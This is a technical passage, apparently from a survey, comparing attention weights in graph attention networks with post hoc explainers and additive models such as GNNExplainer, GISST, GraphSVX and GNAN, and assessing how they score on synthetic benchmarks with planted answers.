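Ying and colleagues also describe a joint effect that involves only structure. In some tasks, an edge matters only if another path connects its two ends, so that the edge closes a cycle. Neither the edge nor the path predicts the label alone, so their joint contribution isn't a simple sum of separate contributions.

A model might output 1 for a node on a complete ring and 0 for any other node. If the ring has six nodes, deleting any one of its edges lowers the output from 1 to 0, and deleting a second edge then changes nothing. If each edge's score were the drop caused by deleting it, the six scores would add up to 6, although the output is only 1. If one edge were already missing, the other five would each score 0.

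In the first layer of a GAT, a node's attention weights depend only on its own features and those of its direct neighbours. Breaking the ring on the far side leaves these weights unchanged, even though it makes both of the node's ring edges irrelevant to the output. In later layers the weights can change, because the break alters the representations that reach the node. But each edge would still have its own weight, and the weights would not show that the edges matter only together.

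However, a GAT may be unable to detect the ring. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) compares two six-node graphs in which every node has three neighbours. One is a triangular prism, and the other has no triangles. If all nodes have identical features, standard message passing gives the same result for both graphs. A GAT that classifies ring nodes correctly may therefore rely on an indirect clue, such as the number of neighbours. A faithful explanation would then show that clue, even if a chemist would rather see the ring.

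### Weights that already depend on features and structure

A GAT computes its attention weights from node features, as Veličković and colleagues stress when they compare it with earlier models whose weights came from structural properties of the nodes. This does not refute the third premise, because a weight can depend on features without identifying them. The model's prediction also depends on the features, and it does not identify them either.

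The reply does work better for a GAT's first layer, where a neighbour's part of the score is a weighted sum of its features:

$$t_j = \mathbf{a}_2^{\top}\mathbf{W}h_j = \sum_k u_k h_{jk}, \qquad \mathbf{u} = \mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{a}_2$$

Each term $u_k h_{jk}$ is feature $k$'s contribution to this sum, so on Cora a user could list the words that raise the attention a paper receives. (In GATv2, a nonlinear function mixes the features before the final dot product, so its score doesn't split up this way.) Such a list explains the attention, but not necessarily the prediction. In the worked example, C's 4 would contribute zero to the sum, although it supplies the whole output.

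Interpretation is further complicated if features act through the weights. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, found that the weights in text models can themselves carry information that later parts of the model use. They call this a combinatorial shortcut and argue that it is one reason attention sometimes highlights commas and full stops. The weights then no longer measure only the importance of the words they multiply. Similarly, B in the worked example affects the output only by changing the weight on C.

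In a GAT's second layer, attention scores can reflect structure as well as features, except in special cases such as when nodes have identical features. However, each score is a single number, so a high score could come from a node's own features, its neighbours' features or the mix of neighbours around it. The second layer's weights therefore depend on more of the graph than the first layer's, but they are also harder to interpret.

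### Multiplying the weight by the message

It would be better to include the message in the explanation. This would be possible for most attention mechanisms, since almost all of them compute weights and then a weighted sum, as Sun and colleagues note in their survey.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) multiplied each attention weight in BERT, a language model, by the length of the vector it scales. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives large weights to the marker that separates two passages, although changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's vectors tended to be short where its weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so BERT was collecting little information from the marker. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, but the vectors still varied in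 length, typically between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average. In a translation model, the weighted lengths also matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights alone.

The table applies this idea to the worked example. The "signed contribution" is the weight multiplied by the neighbour's second feature, which is the only part of the message that affects the output.

| C's second feature | Edge | Weight | Weight × message length | Signed contribution | Change in output if deleted |
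|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B to A | 1/2 | 0.35 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | C to A | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| −4 | B to A | 1/2 | 0.35 | 0 | −1 |
| −4 | C to A | 1/4 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

Using the length corrects the ranking, since C now comes before B. But B still scores 0.35 for a feature in its message that does not affect the output, and C's score is the same whether its second feature is 4 or −4. The signed contributions fix both problems and add up to the output. Each neighbour's contribution can also be split by feature, because a first-layer message is a sum over features. Here C's second feature would score 1 and everything else would score 0.

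So a one-layer GAT contains the information that Ying and colleagues ask for, but not in its attention weights alone. Extracting this information from a deeper model takes more work, because the messages pass through nonlinear functions and further attention layers.

Signed contributions also treat the weights as fixed, so they miss B's effect on the weights. Setting B's first feature to zero would make all three weights 1/3 and raise the output from 1 to 4/3, yet that feature has a score of 0.

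*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* compares attention with LIME, a post hoc method that removes random words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. For long documents, a word's LIME score is roughly proportional to its signed contribution minus that of the placeholder that replaces it. If the word's message has no effect on the final layer's output, the word's own term is zero, whatever its attention weight. The placeholder gets its own share of the attention, but deleting an edge in a graph leaves no placeholder, so the remaining neighbours receive the edge's whole weight. In a neighbourhood of three nodes, this redistribution can matter as much as the message itself.

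### When edge scores are enough

The second premise is too demanding for some questions, such as which contacts exposed a person to an infection. In the synthetic infection data that Shin and colleagues used, a node's only feature records whether it is infected. Features and structure still interact, since a path from a healthy node would not explain an exposure. But the reader knows this in advance and needs only the edges.

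In Cora, a large weight on a citation could reflect any of hundreds of words. In molecules, the weights don't show whether an atom's type or its position made the model predict toxicity. Edge scores seem to be enough when the role of the features is obvious, or when the user has to choose among edges, for example to decide which citations to check.

Ying and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with attention by measuring how well each method found the decisive edges in four synthetic datasets. At least two of these, BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles (rings of six nodes attached to a tree), have no node features. The researchers also compared feature scores in two examples, but only between GNNExplainer and a gradient method. Their numerical results therefore measure how well attention ranks edges, but don't test whether an explanation needs features as well as edges.

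### Feature scores without interactions

Adding feature scores answers only part of the objection. GNNExplainer and GISST score both edges and features, but separately. In the worked example, high scores for the edge from C and for the second feature would be correct, but they wouldn't show whether that feature mattered at B, at C or at both. GNNExplainer chooses its edges and features together, so they should support the prediction as a set, but its output doesn't describe how they combined. The objection is therefore a good reason to add feature scores to attention, but its point about interactions also applies to these two methods.

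*Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (2025) describes a more recent explainer with a similar gap. It generates a typical graph for each class, first the structure and then the node features. It uses a separate feature model for each type of node, but doesn't capture more complex dependence between features and structure. When the researchers tried to model that dependence, the generated features became less realistic.

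Interactions can have scores of their own. Shapley values divide a prediction among its inputs by averaging the effect of adding each input to every combination of the others. They would assign 1/2 each to the edge from C and to C's second feature. A Shapley interaction score would instead assign 1 to the pair, showing that neither works alone. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses the sparse pattern of interactions in GNNs to compute such scores efficiently for groups of any size. The scores could be harder to read than to compute, since a Cora paper with four neighbours has 5,732 pairs of an edge and a word feature, although most of the words are absent from any one paper.

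Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues build the separation into the model instead. Their starting point is that a product of a feature effect and a structure effect hides several terms. For example, if $x$ describes a node's features and $u$ its position in the graph, then

$$(3 + x)(2 + u) = 6 + 2x + 3u + xu$$

The product of a structure term and a feature term contains a constant, a feature effect, a structure effect and an interaction. An attention weight multiplied by a message is also a product, so these parts cannot be identified from the weight or the message alone.

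AMIGA, a model by Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues, describes the structure around a node by counting the small patterns, or motifs, it belongs to, such as triangles. It then gives each node three contributions, one from its features, one from its motifs and one from their interaction. Each contribution is adjusted to average zero over a reference population based on the training graphs, so a pure feature effect can't end up in the interaction. The researchers prove that this makes the division unique, although a different reference population could give a different one. In a test on random graphs with a known formula, AMIGA was given the correct motifs and closely recovered all three contributions from labels for whole graphs.

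They also trained AMIGA to predict whether molecules cause mutations. One motif's interaction with fluorine atoms raised the score, while its interactions with bromine, iodine and sulphur lowered it. In one molecule, the features contributed −0.70 to the total, the motifs 0.12 and the interactions −2.25. Separate lists of important atoms and important motifs would have missed most of that prediction. However, these numbers describe AMIGA, and a GAT trained on the same molecules could combine features and structure differently. AMIGA was also less accurate than GIN on this dataset (AUROC 0.83 versus 0.87).

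## Methods that score edges and features together

GNNExplainer searches for a small set of edges and features that preserves a trained GNN's prediction. GISST learns its scores while the GNN trains. Both score edges and features, but neither shows which features mattered at which nodes. Methods based on Shapley values and additive models can show more of this, though each leaves something out.

### GNNExplainer's objective

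GNNExplainer starts from the part of the graph that can affect the target node. Ying and colleagues define the best explanation as the subgraph $G_S$ and the selection of features $F$ that have the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S,\,F}\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S,\; X = X_S^F)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $X_S^F$ contains the selected features of the nodes in $G_S$. The first term is constant because the trained model doesn't change. Maximising the mutual information therefore means minimising the uncertainty that remains when the explanation is the model's only input. A limit on the size of $G_S$ stops the method from returning the whole neighbourhood.

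Minimising uncertainty can select a subgraph that makes the model confident of a different class from the one it originally predicted. To explain why the model predicted class $y$, Ying and colleagues instead minimise $-\log P(Y = y)$, which raises the probability of $y$. Users can also substitute another class for $y$ to find what would support that class.

### From subgraphs to masks

Thirty edges have more than a billion subgraphs, so GNNExplainer can't try them all. It replaces the search with an optimisation over continuous masks:

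1. Each edge gets a number, and the sigmoid function maps it to a value $\omega$ between 0 and 1. This edge mask treats each edge as present with probability $\omega$, independently of the others.
2. Instead of sampling subgraphs, the method multiplies each edge by its mask and runs the GNN on this weighted graph. The shortcut has a mathematical justification only for convex functions, which neural networks are not, but Ying and colleagues found that it often worked well.
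3. A feature mask $F$ holds one number per feature, which applies to every node in the explanation. The GNN receives the features $Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F$, where $\odot$ multiplies element by element and $Z$ is a random draw from the values each feature takes in the data. Multiplying by $F$ alone would have no effect on a feature that is already zero, although the absence of a word can matter too.
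4. Gradient descent adjusts both masks for 100 to 300 steps, while the GNN's own parameters stay fixed.

The loss for the edge mask, with its two main penalties, is

$$-\log P(Y = y) + \alpha \sum_e \omega_e + \frac{\beta}{|E|} \sum_e H(\omega_e)$$

where $H(\omega) = -\omega\log\omega - (1-\omega)\log(1-\omega)$ and $|E|$ is the number of edges. The first penalty makes every edge costly, so edges that don't help the prediction move towards 0. The second is largest at $\omega = 1/2$ and pushes the masks towards 0 or 1. The feature mask has similar penalties.

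The last step turns the edge mask into a subgraph. The software drops edges that score below a threshold, which it sets as high as possible while keeping a minimum number of nodes in the connected piece around the target. Ying and colleagues set this minimum to ten on real datasets and to the size of the planted answer on synthetic ones. The user therefore largely chooses the size of the explanation.

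The worked example shows what the masks can find. A's output of 1 came from C's second feature, while B only drew attention away from C. Suppose the edge masks scale the messages and a masked feature becomes zero. With a mask $\omega_C$ on the edge from C and masks $F_1$ and $F_2$ on the two features, the output is

$$\frac{4\,\omega_C F_2}{2 + 2^{F_1}}$$

The output is highest when $\omega_C$ and $F_2$ are 1 and $F_1$ is 0. B's mask doesn't appear in the formula, so the size penalty removes B's edge. GNNExplainer would therefore correctly highlight the edge from C and the second feature, whereas attention gave B the largest weight. But GNNExplainer would also give the first feature a score of 0, although that feature lowered the output from 4/3 to 1.

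### How joint the masks are

The product $\omega_C F_2$ makes the benefit of keeping the edge depend on keeping the feature, but neither list of scores includes this product.

A shared feature mask can also hide opposite effects of the same feature. Suppose one word adds 2 to a paper's score when it appears in the paper itself but subtracts 1 when it appears in a cited paper, and a second word in the cited paper adds 3. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the masks on the two words and $\omega$ is the mask on the citation edge, the score is $2F_1 + \omega(3F_2 - F_1)$. This is largest, at 4, when all three masks are 1, so the explanation marks the first word as important without showing that it lowered the score in the cited paper.

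A mask that treats edges as independent can't represent "one or the other" when either of two edges would be enough. If both edges had a mask value of 1/2, a quarter of the subgraphs would contain both edges and a quarter would contain neither. The penalties favour keeping one edge and dropping the other, and the random starting values may determine which one is kept.

He et al. found that the edge mask often contains little more than the signs of the edge gradients. They proved that for a GNN with one linear layer, the mutual information is highest when the explanation contains exactly the edges that push the output towards the predicted class. In deeper networks, if an edge's gradient is positive at every mask value, its mask value should end up near 1 unless the size penalty outweighs the gradient, even if the edge has a much smaller effect than another edge.

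One test of GNNExplainer used a graph of 2,000 nodes, ten of them red, ten blue and the rest grey. A one-layer GNN predicted whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. GNNExplainer's masks had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with a simple rule that gives 1 to edges with a clearly positive gradient and 0 to all others. In a four-layer GNN that predicted the distance to an infected node, the similarity to such a rule was 0.847.

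In the first test, GNNExplainer gave a score of zero both to edges that opposed the prediction and to irrelevant edges. Running it again with the opposite class as $y$ recovered the opposing edges. The theory applies less well to graph classification, where almost all gradients changed sign as He and colleagues lowered the masks from 1 to 0.

### GISST

GISST works with many GNN architectures, but it learns its scores during training, so it can't explain a model that someone has already trained. It first gives each feature $l$ a probability $p_l$ of being important, and then computes a probability for each edge from the features scaled by $p$:

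$$p_l = \sigma(m_l), \qquad P_{ij} = \sigma\left(\mathbf{b}^{\top}[\,x_i \odot p \,\|\, x_j \odot p\,]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and the numbers $m_l$ and the vector $\mathbf{b}$ are learned during training. The scaling reduces the influence of unimportant features on the edge probabilities. The GNN then receives the graph with each edge multiplied by $P_{ij}$ and each feature by $p_l$.

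The edge formula resembles a GAT's attention score, but a sigmoid replaces the softmax, so all the edges around a node can have probabilities near 1. Each edge has one probability for the whole network, so there is no need to combine scores across layers and heads. But like a GAT, GISST ranks neighbours statically, because its formula splits into a term for $i$ and a term for $j$.

Lin and colleagues train everything with a single loss:

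$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1 \overline{P} + \lambda_2 \overline{H(P)} + \lambda_3 \overline{p} + \lambda_4 \overline{H(p)}$$

The first term is the classification error, the bars denote averages, and the $\lambda$s set the strength of the penalties on size and entropy. (The paper prints the entropy without its minus sign, which would push probabilities towards 1/2, but the text makes the intention clear.)

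These learned probabilities are the same for every target node, and the scores for the whole dataset come directly from them. To explain a single prediction, Lin and colleagues instead use the gradient of its loss with respect to each probability as the score.

To test the feature scores, Lin and colleagues gave the nodes in four synthetic datasets 40 informative features, which differed between classes, and 10 noise features. They then measured what share of each method's 40 top-scoring features were informative.

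| Method | BA-House | BA-Community | Tree-Cycle | Tree-Grid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.750 | 0.775 | 0.825 | 0.800 | 0.788 |
| GISST | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.925 | 0.825 |

GISST has the best average score, but the scale is misleading. A random ranking would score 0.80 on average, and no method can score below 0.75, because at least 30 of any 40 features must be informative. GISST got this minimum score on the first two datasets, where it ranked all ten noise features in its top 40. On Tree-Grid, it did much better than chance, since a random ranking would do that well less than 0.1% of the time.

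GISST may have described its model faithfully despite the low scores. In the first two datasets, the class averages of an informative feature differed by 1 and its standard deviation was only 0.15, so a few features would be enough to separate the classes. A penalty on size would encourage the model to ignore most of the other informative features, and a faithful explanation would then rank them low. GISST did better on the two tree datasets, where the standard deviation was 0.5, which made combining many features more useful.

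### Shapley values for nodes and features

*GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) extended Shapley values to the nodes around a target and the target's own features. The method repeatedly removes some nodes or features and runs the GNN again. It isolates each removed node from the graph and replaces each removed feature with its average over the dataset. A linear regression on the resulting predictions then gives a score for each node and each feature, with the runs weighted so that the scores approximate Shapley values.

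GraphSVX scores can be negative, so they can distinguish inputs that count against a prediction from irrelevant ones. But the method scores only the target's features, not its neighbours'. In the worked example, it would identify node C but not C's second feature. Duval and Malliaros describe a variant that removes a feature from the target and its neighbours at once. On BA-Community, this variant found all the important features, compared with 65% for the standard method. However, it can't be combined with node scores because the two kinds of effect overlap.

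To save time, GraphSVX varies the features with all neighbours removed, and varies the neighbours with all features present. If $f_v$ is the prediction for target $v$, the scores then satisfy

$$\sum \text{feature scores} = f_v(\text{isolated}) - \text{average prediction}$$

$$\sum \text{node scores} = f_v(\text{full graph}) - f_v(\text{isolated})$$

GraphSVX credits any interaction between the target node's features and its neighbours entirely to the neighbours. Suppose the output is 1 if the target has a certain feature and a certain neighbour, and 0 otherwise. Ordinary Shapley values would give the feature and the neighbour 1/2 each, but GraphSVX gives the neighbour 1 and the feature 0.

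### Interactions between nodes

Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*, score pairs of nodes. Given a set $T$ of other nodes, the interaction between nodes $i$ and $j$ is

$$f(T \cup \{i,j\}) - f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T \cup \{j\}) + f(T)$$

which is zero if their effects simply add up. The index averages this quantity over many sets $T$.

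Removing nodes often breaks a graph into pieces, and a GNN may behave oddly on fragments unlike its training data. Bui and colleagues therefore run the model on each connected piece separately and add the results. As a result, two nodes $i$ and $j$ that are joined only through node $k$ can interact only in sets that include $k$. Their explainer, MAGE, looks for connected groups of nodes with strong interactions, including groups that lower the score of the predicted class. MAGE's F1 score for finding the planted answer on one synthetic dataset fell from 0.858 to 0.709 when Bui and colleagues replaced their interaction index with one that ignores the graph's structure.

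*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* also treats nodes as the units, and replaces all the features of an absent node with their averages over the graph. Its method, GraphSHAP-IQ, needed 7,693 runs of the model instead of about a billion for a molecule with 30 atoms, because most groups of nodes are too spread out to interact. The result is exact only if the GNN pools its node representations and computes its output linearly.

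Unlike the masks, both methods report interactions, but only between nodes. They could show that a nitrogen atom and two oxygen atoms matter together, but not which features of each atom matter.

### Models whose terms are the explanation

Additive models avoid a separate explaining method by computing the prediction as a sum that people can read. Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, introduced GNAN, whose output for node $i$, before a final activation function, is

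$$\sum_j \sum_k \frac{1}{n_{ij}}\;\rho\!\left(\frac{1}{1+d_{ij}}\right) f_k(x_{jk})$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of nodes at that distance from $i$. Small neural networks learn the function $\rho$, which sets how much each distance counts, and a function $f_k$ for each feature. Each term is the exact contribution of feature $k$ at node $j$, which GNNExplainer and GISST do not provide.

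On a dataset of molecules that may cause mutations, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues draw the whole model as one curve for distance and one bar for each of 14 atom types. A heatmap of the products shows, for example, how much a calcium atom two steps away adds to the score. The same plots for Cora would be much harder to read, because that dataset has far more features and classes.

The formula limits what GNAN can learn. An atom's contribution depends on its type and position but not on its neighbours' types, so the model can't treat a nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms as a unit. The basic version also uses the same $\rho$ for every feature, so it can't learn that one word matters mainly in the paper itself and another mainly in the papers it cites. And GNAN has no edge scores, because edges affect the output only through distances.

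GNAN's accuracy is nonetheless close to that of ordinary GNNs on many datasets. GNAN and GATv2 scored 81.1% and 83.1% on Cora, 86.9% and 84.4% on PubMed, and 76.9% and 80.4% on NCI1, a dataset of chemical compounds.

Kor Sade and colleagues adapted GNAN for Ex-GraphRAG, their system for answering biomedical questions. Each node carries a text embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that mean little individually, so one function processes the whole list. As a result, the model gives exact scores for nodes but none for features. On small graphs, the system's top answer was right for 28.5% of questions, slightly fewer than with a GAT. On larger graphs, it was right for 29.3%, slightly more than with a GAT but well below the figure for GIN.

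A node's exact contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose a target is joined to node K, and K to node J. K's features contribute 0 and J's contribute 1, so K scores 0. But removing K also disconnects J, which can reduce the output to 0. When Kor Sade and colleagues gave the language model a text description of only the 25 highest-scoring nodes, the share of correct top answers on the larger graphs fell from 29.3% to 21.2%. The low-scoring nodes they removed often connected the high-scoring ones, and they think this explains the drop. However, the language model also lost the facts in the removed descriptions, and without a test of 25 random nodes it's hard to tell how useful the scores were for choosing nodes.

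### Comparison with reading attention

The main practical advantage of attention is its cost. The table compares what each method scores and how much extra computation it needs.

| Method | What it scores | Works on an already trained GNN | Extra computation per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Edges, per layer and head | Only if it has attention | None |
| GNNExplainer | Edges, and features across the subgraph | Yes | 100–300 optimisation steps |
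| GISST | Edges, and features across the graph | No | One gradient calculation |
| GraphSVX | Nodes, and the target's features | Yes | 400–1,500 samples in four tests |
| MAGE | Pairs and groups of nodes | Yes | 2,000–3,000 model runs in two tests |
| GraphSHAP-IQ | Groups of nodes | Yes, with a linear output | 7,693 model runs for one molecule |
| GNAN | Each feature at each node | No | Almost none |

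In Duval and Malliaros's tests, GraphSVX took 2.1 to 8.3 seconds per node and GNNExplainer took 6.6 to 7.3. These times are acceptable for a few predictions but slow for thousands. MAGE takes little computation for a method of its kind. On a dataset of film-review sentences, it needed 2,000 model runs, while SubgraphX, an earlier method based on Shapley values, needed 255,000. MAGE also had higher fidelity (0.337 compared with 0.225).

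The same trained model and input always give the same attention weights or GNAN terms. GNNExplainer can give different masks from different starting values, and the explanations from GraphSVX and MAGE depend on which samples they draw. Duval and Malliaros compared GraphSVX's explanations for a GCN and a GAT trained on Cora, and found an overlap of 0.76 between the sets of top-ranked nodes and features (their intersection divided by their union). Some of the difference may arise because the two models rely on different inputs.

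The other methods have an advantage in faithfulness because they test the model's output or decompose it exactly, while an attention weight shows only how much of a message gets through. Duval and Malliaros provide some indirect evidence from GATs trained on Cora and PubMed, to which they added nodes with random features and random edges. The average attention weight was 0.11 for these noisy nodes and 0.15 for ordinary ones. GraphSVX included almost none of the noisy nodes in its explanations, and GNNExplainer did nearly as well. This suggests that both methods separate noise from useful neighbours better than attention does, but the averages don't show how much the weights of noisy and ordinary nodes overlap.

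Results from 2025 and 2026 complicate the choice. He and colleagues show that GNNExplainer may yield little more than the signs of gradients, which take much less computation. Kor Sade and colleagues obtain exact scores but do not compare them with attention weights or post hoc scores in the same system.

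## How attention scores on graphs with a planted answer

Synthetic datasets let researchers compare attention directly with post hoc methods. The datasets' designers choose which edges determine each label, so researchers can check whether an explanation ranks those edges (the planted answer) above the rest. Attention weights averaged over layers have mostly done worse on this test than post hoc methods. GAtt, which combines the weights along each route to the target node, has done better than most post hoc methods. These scores are weaker evidence if the GAT failed to learn the task or learned it without using the planted edges.

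### The benchmarks

Ying and colleagues built four datasets to evaluate GNNExplainer, and many later studies reuse them. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) added three more, including Infection.

| Dataset | Background graph | Planted answer | What the network predicts | Node features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | Random graph of 300 nodes, a few with very many neighbours | Edges of the attached five-node houses | Top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside | None |
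| BA-Community | Two BA-Shapes graphs combined | Edges of the houses | Position, and which of the two graphs | Random numbers that differ between the two graphs |
| Tree-Cycles | Binary tree | Edges of the attached six-node rings | Ring or tree | None |
| Tree-Grid | Binary tree | Edges of the attached 3×3 grids | Grid or tree | None |
| Infection | Random graph with a few infected nodes | Shortest path from the nearest infected node | Number of steps to that node | Infected or not |

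Most studies score explanations by AUROC, with the planted edges as the positive cases.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked edges are right. Suppose 200 edges can affect a target, two of them form the infection path, and a method ranks both just below ten irrelevant edges. Its AUROC is 188/198, or 0.95, but none of its top ten edges is on the path. This may be why *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin et al., 2022) found that example explanations on Infection looked little like the planted path, even though the methods scored fairly high over the whole dataset.

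### Attention as a baseline

Ying and colleagues report that GNNExplainer scored 17.1% higher than attention and gradients on average, and up to 43.0% higher on Tree-Grid. For that dataset, *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?* (2021) lists scores of 0.875 for GNNExplainer and 0.667 for gradients, which makes GNNExplainer only 31% higher. If the reported percentages were calculated from those scores, the 43.0% is the gain over attention, which would have scored about 0.61.

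Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced PGExplainer in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*. PGExplainer trains one small neural network to produce edge masks for all predictions. They tested it on Ying and colleagues' four datasets and on two graph classification datasets, BA-2motifs and MUTAG. Each BA-2motifs graph contains either a house or a five-node ring, and MUTAG contains molecules that may cause mutations. PGExplainer beat every baseline, including averaged attention, on all six datasets.

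The two papers use different correct answers for MUTAG. Ying and colleagues credit GNNExplainer for highlighting carbon rings as well as two chemical groups, NH₂ and NO₂. Luo and colleagues accept only the two groups, because carbon rings appear in harmless molecules too. Weights concentrated on a ring would therefore count as correct only by Ying and colleagues' standard.

Lin and colleagues measured precision instead of AUROC. They extracted a small connected subgraph around the target, as GNNExplainer does, and calculated what share of its edges were planted. Their datasets have the same structures as Ying and colleagues', but every node has 50 features.

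| Method | BA-House | BA-Community | Tree-Cycle | Tree-Grid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 0.588 | 0.213 | 0.715 | 0.609 | 0.531 |
| Gradients | 0.650 | 0.539 | 0.858 | 0.853 | 0.725 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.324 | 0.583 | 0.613 | 0.753 | 0.568 |
| GISST | 0.708 | 0.576 | 0.917 | 0.886 | 0.772 |

Attention had the lowest average, mostly because of BA-Community, but it beat GNNExplainer on two of the four datasets. Its average recall, the share of planted edges that the extracted piece contains, was 0.34, the same as GNNExplainer's and slightly higher than that of gradients (0.30) or GISST (0.32).

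*Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) included tasks closer to chemistry. In four, the network predicted whether a molecule contained certain groups of atoms, such as both a fluoride and a carbonyl group. A fifth task concerned solubility, and three came from Ying and colleagues. If a molecule contained the same group twice, an explanation could highlight either copy. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues concluded that attention "performed poorly", but added that they had tried only one way of turning it into an explanation.

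The planted answers are atoms, so they averaged each edge's weight over the layers and gave half of it to the atom at each end. In a layer without self-loops, only the weights that an atom receives in its neighbours' updates can distinguish it from other atoms, as with the amino-acid totals in the protein study. A weakness of that method is that these weights depend partly on the pattern of bonds, because an atom with a single neighbour has to give that neighbour its full weight.

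### Comparing methods on the same model

Ying et al., Luo et al. and Lin et al. each trained a separate GAT for the attention baseline and applied the other methods to a different GNN. A low score for attention in these studies could therefore come from the GAT rather than its attention weights. The results of Sanchez-Lengeling et al. give some reason to suspect this, because most of the other methods they tested also scored lower on GATs than on other networks.

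Shin and colleagues avoided the problem by applying the methods to the same three-layer GAT and GATv2 models. The one exception in the table is FastDnX, which explains a simpler model trained to imitate the original. The scores are AUROCs.

| Method | GAT, BA-Shapes | GAT, Infection | GATv2, BA-Shapes | GATv2, Infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| GAtt | 0.96 | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
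| Gradients | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| PGExplainer | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| FastDnX | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Random scores | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

GNNExplainer scores higher than averaged attention in every column, so Ying and colleagues' result doesn't come only from comparing different models. But GAtt, which uses the same attention weights, scores higher than GNNExplainer in every column. The weights therefore contain more information about the planted answer than the earlier studies suggested, and averaging loses much of it.

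Averaging fails most clearly for GATv2 on Infection, where it scores 0.47 even though the model classified 99.9% of test nodes correctly. Shin and colleagues scored only nodes with a single shortest path to the nearest infected node. If that path is three steps long, information from the infected node can reach the target in a three-layer network only along it, so a network that gets almost every label right must be using it. For closer targets, information can also take detours. A weak model or a wrong planted answer is therefore unlikely to explain the low score. GAtt scored highest of any method here but reached only 0.86, so the path seems hard to recover from this model.

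Results for post hoc methods also vary a lot with the model and setup. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) lists an AUROC of 0.963 for PGExplainer on BA-Shapes, but in Shin and colleagues' tests PGExplainer scored 0.83 on the GAT and no better than chance on the GATv2. When Yuan and colleagues reran it on BA-Shapes and BA-Community, it scored lower than originally reported. A difference of a few hundredths between two methods in one paper is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

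### Whether the GAT could learn the task

Three of Ying and colleagues' datasets have no node features. A GAT that receives identical features for every node gives them all the same output, as shown earlier. On BA-Shapes, such a GAT could be at most 43% accurate, because the largest class, the nodes outside the houses, contains 300 of the 700 nodes.

Ying and colleagues report that all their GNNs reached at least 95% on node classification. If that includes the GAT, it must either have received input that distinguished the nodes or have differed from the standard design. They don't specify what replaced the missing features. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues leave a similar question open, since they describe BA-Shapes and Tree-Grid as containing only structure but report more than 95% predictive performance for their models.

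BA-2motifs may be a worse case. According to Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, its node features are constant and its graphs all seem to be the same size. A standard GAT with these features would give the same prediction for every graph, whether it contained a house or a ring. If Luo and colleagues trained their GAT on such features, it couldn't tell the two classes apart, so there was no difference in its predictions for the attention weights to explain.

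Shin and colleagues' models had informative features on both datasets and could learn both tasks. The three-layer GAT classified 95.7% of test nodes correctly on BA-Shapes and 92.7% on Infection.

Lin and colleagues' models had the opposite problem, because their features made the task too easy. In the two tree datasets, the class averages of each of the 40 informative features differ by two standard deviations, so together the features separate the classes by more than twelve. A classifier could predict a node's label from that node's features alone, without using any edges. The attention weights on the planted edges may then have had little effect on the predictions, in which case low precision would not show that the weights explain the model poorly.

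### High scores without an explanation

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the pitfalls that Faber and colleagues found in planted answers:

- **Default predictions.** A network can predict one class unless it finds evidence for another. The pattern planted for the default class then plays no part in the prediction.
- **Redundant evidence.** Part of the pattern may be enough for the correct label, so the network can ignore the rest.
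- **Trivial explanations.** A simple rule, such as choosing the edges nearest the target, may recover the planted answer without any information about the network.
- **Weak or mismatched models.** A network may have learned the task badly, or its design may force it to process other parts of the graph.

Trivial explanations are a particular concern for attention on BA-Shapes, because equal weights would already favour the houses. Based on the edge count in Luo and colleagues, a node outside the houses has about ten neighbours on average, while most house nodes have two or three. With self-loops, equal attention gives an edge a weight of 1/3 or 1/4 if it leads into a typical house node, but only 1/11 if it leads into a node with ten neighbours. A GAT that had learned nothing would therefore rank most house edges above most other edges. This effect may explain much of the 0.80 for averaged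 attention, which Shin and colleagues compared with random scores but not with equal weights. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues tested untrained networks and found scores near chance on average, but they scored atoms and nodes instead of edges.

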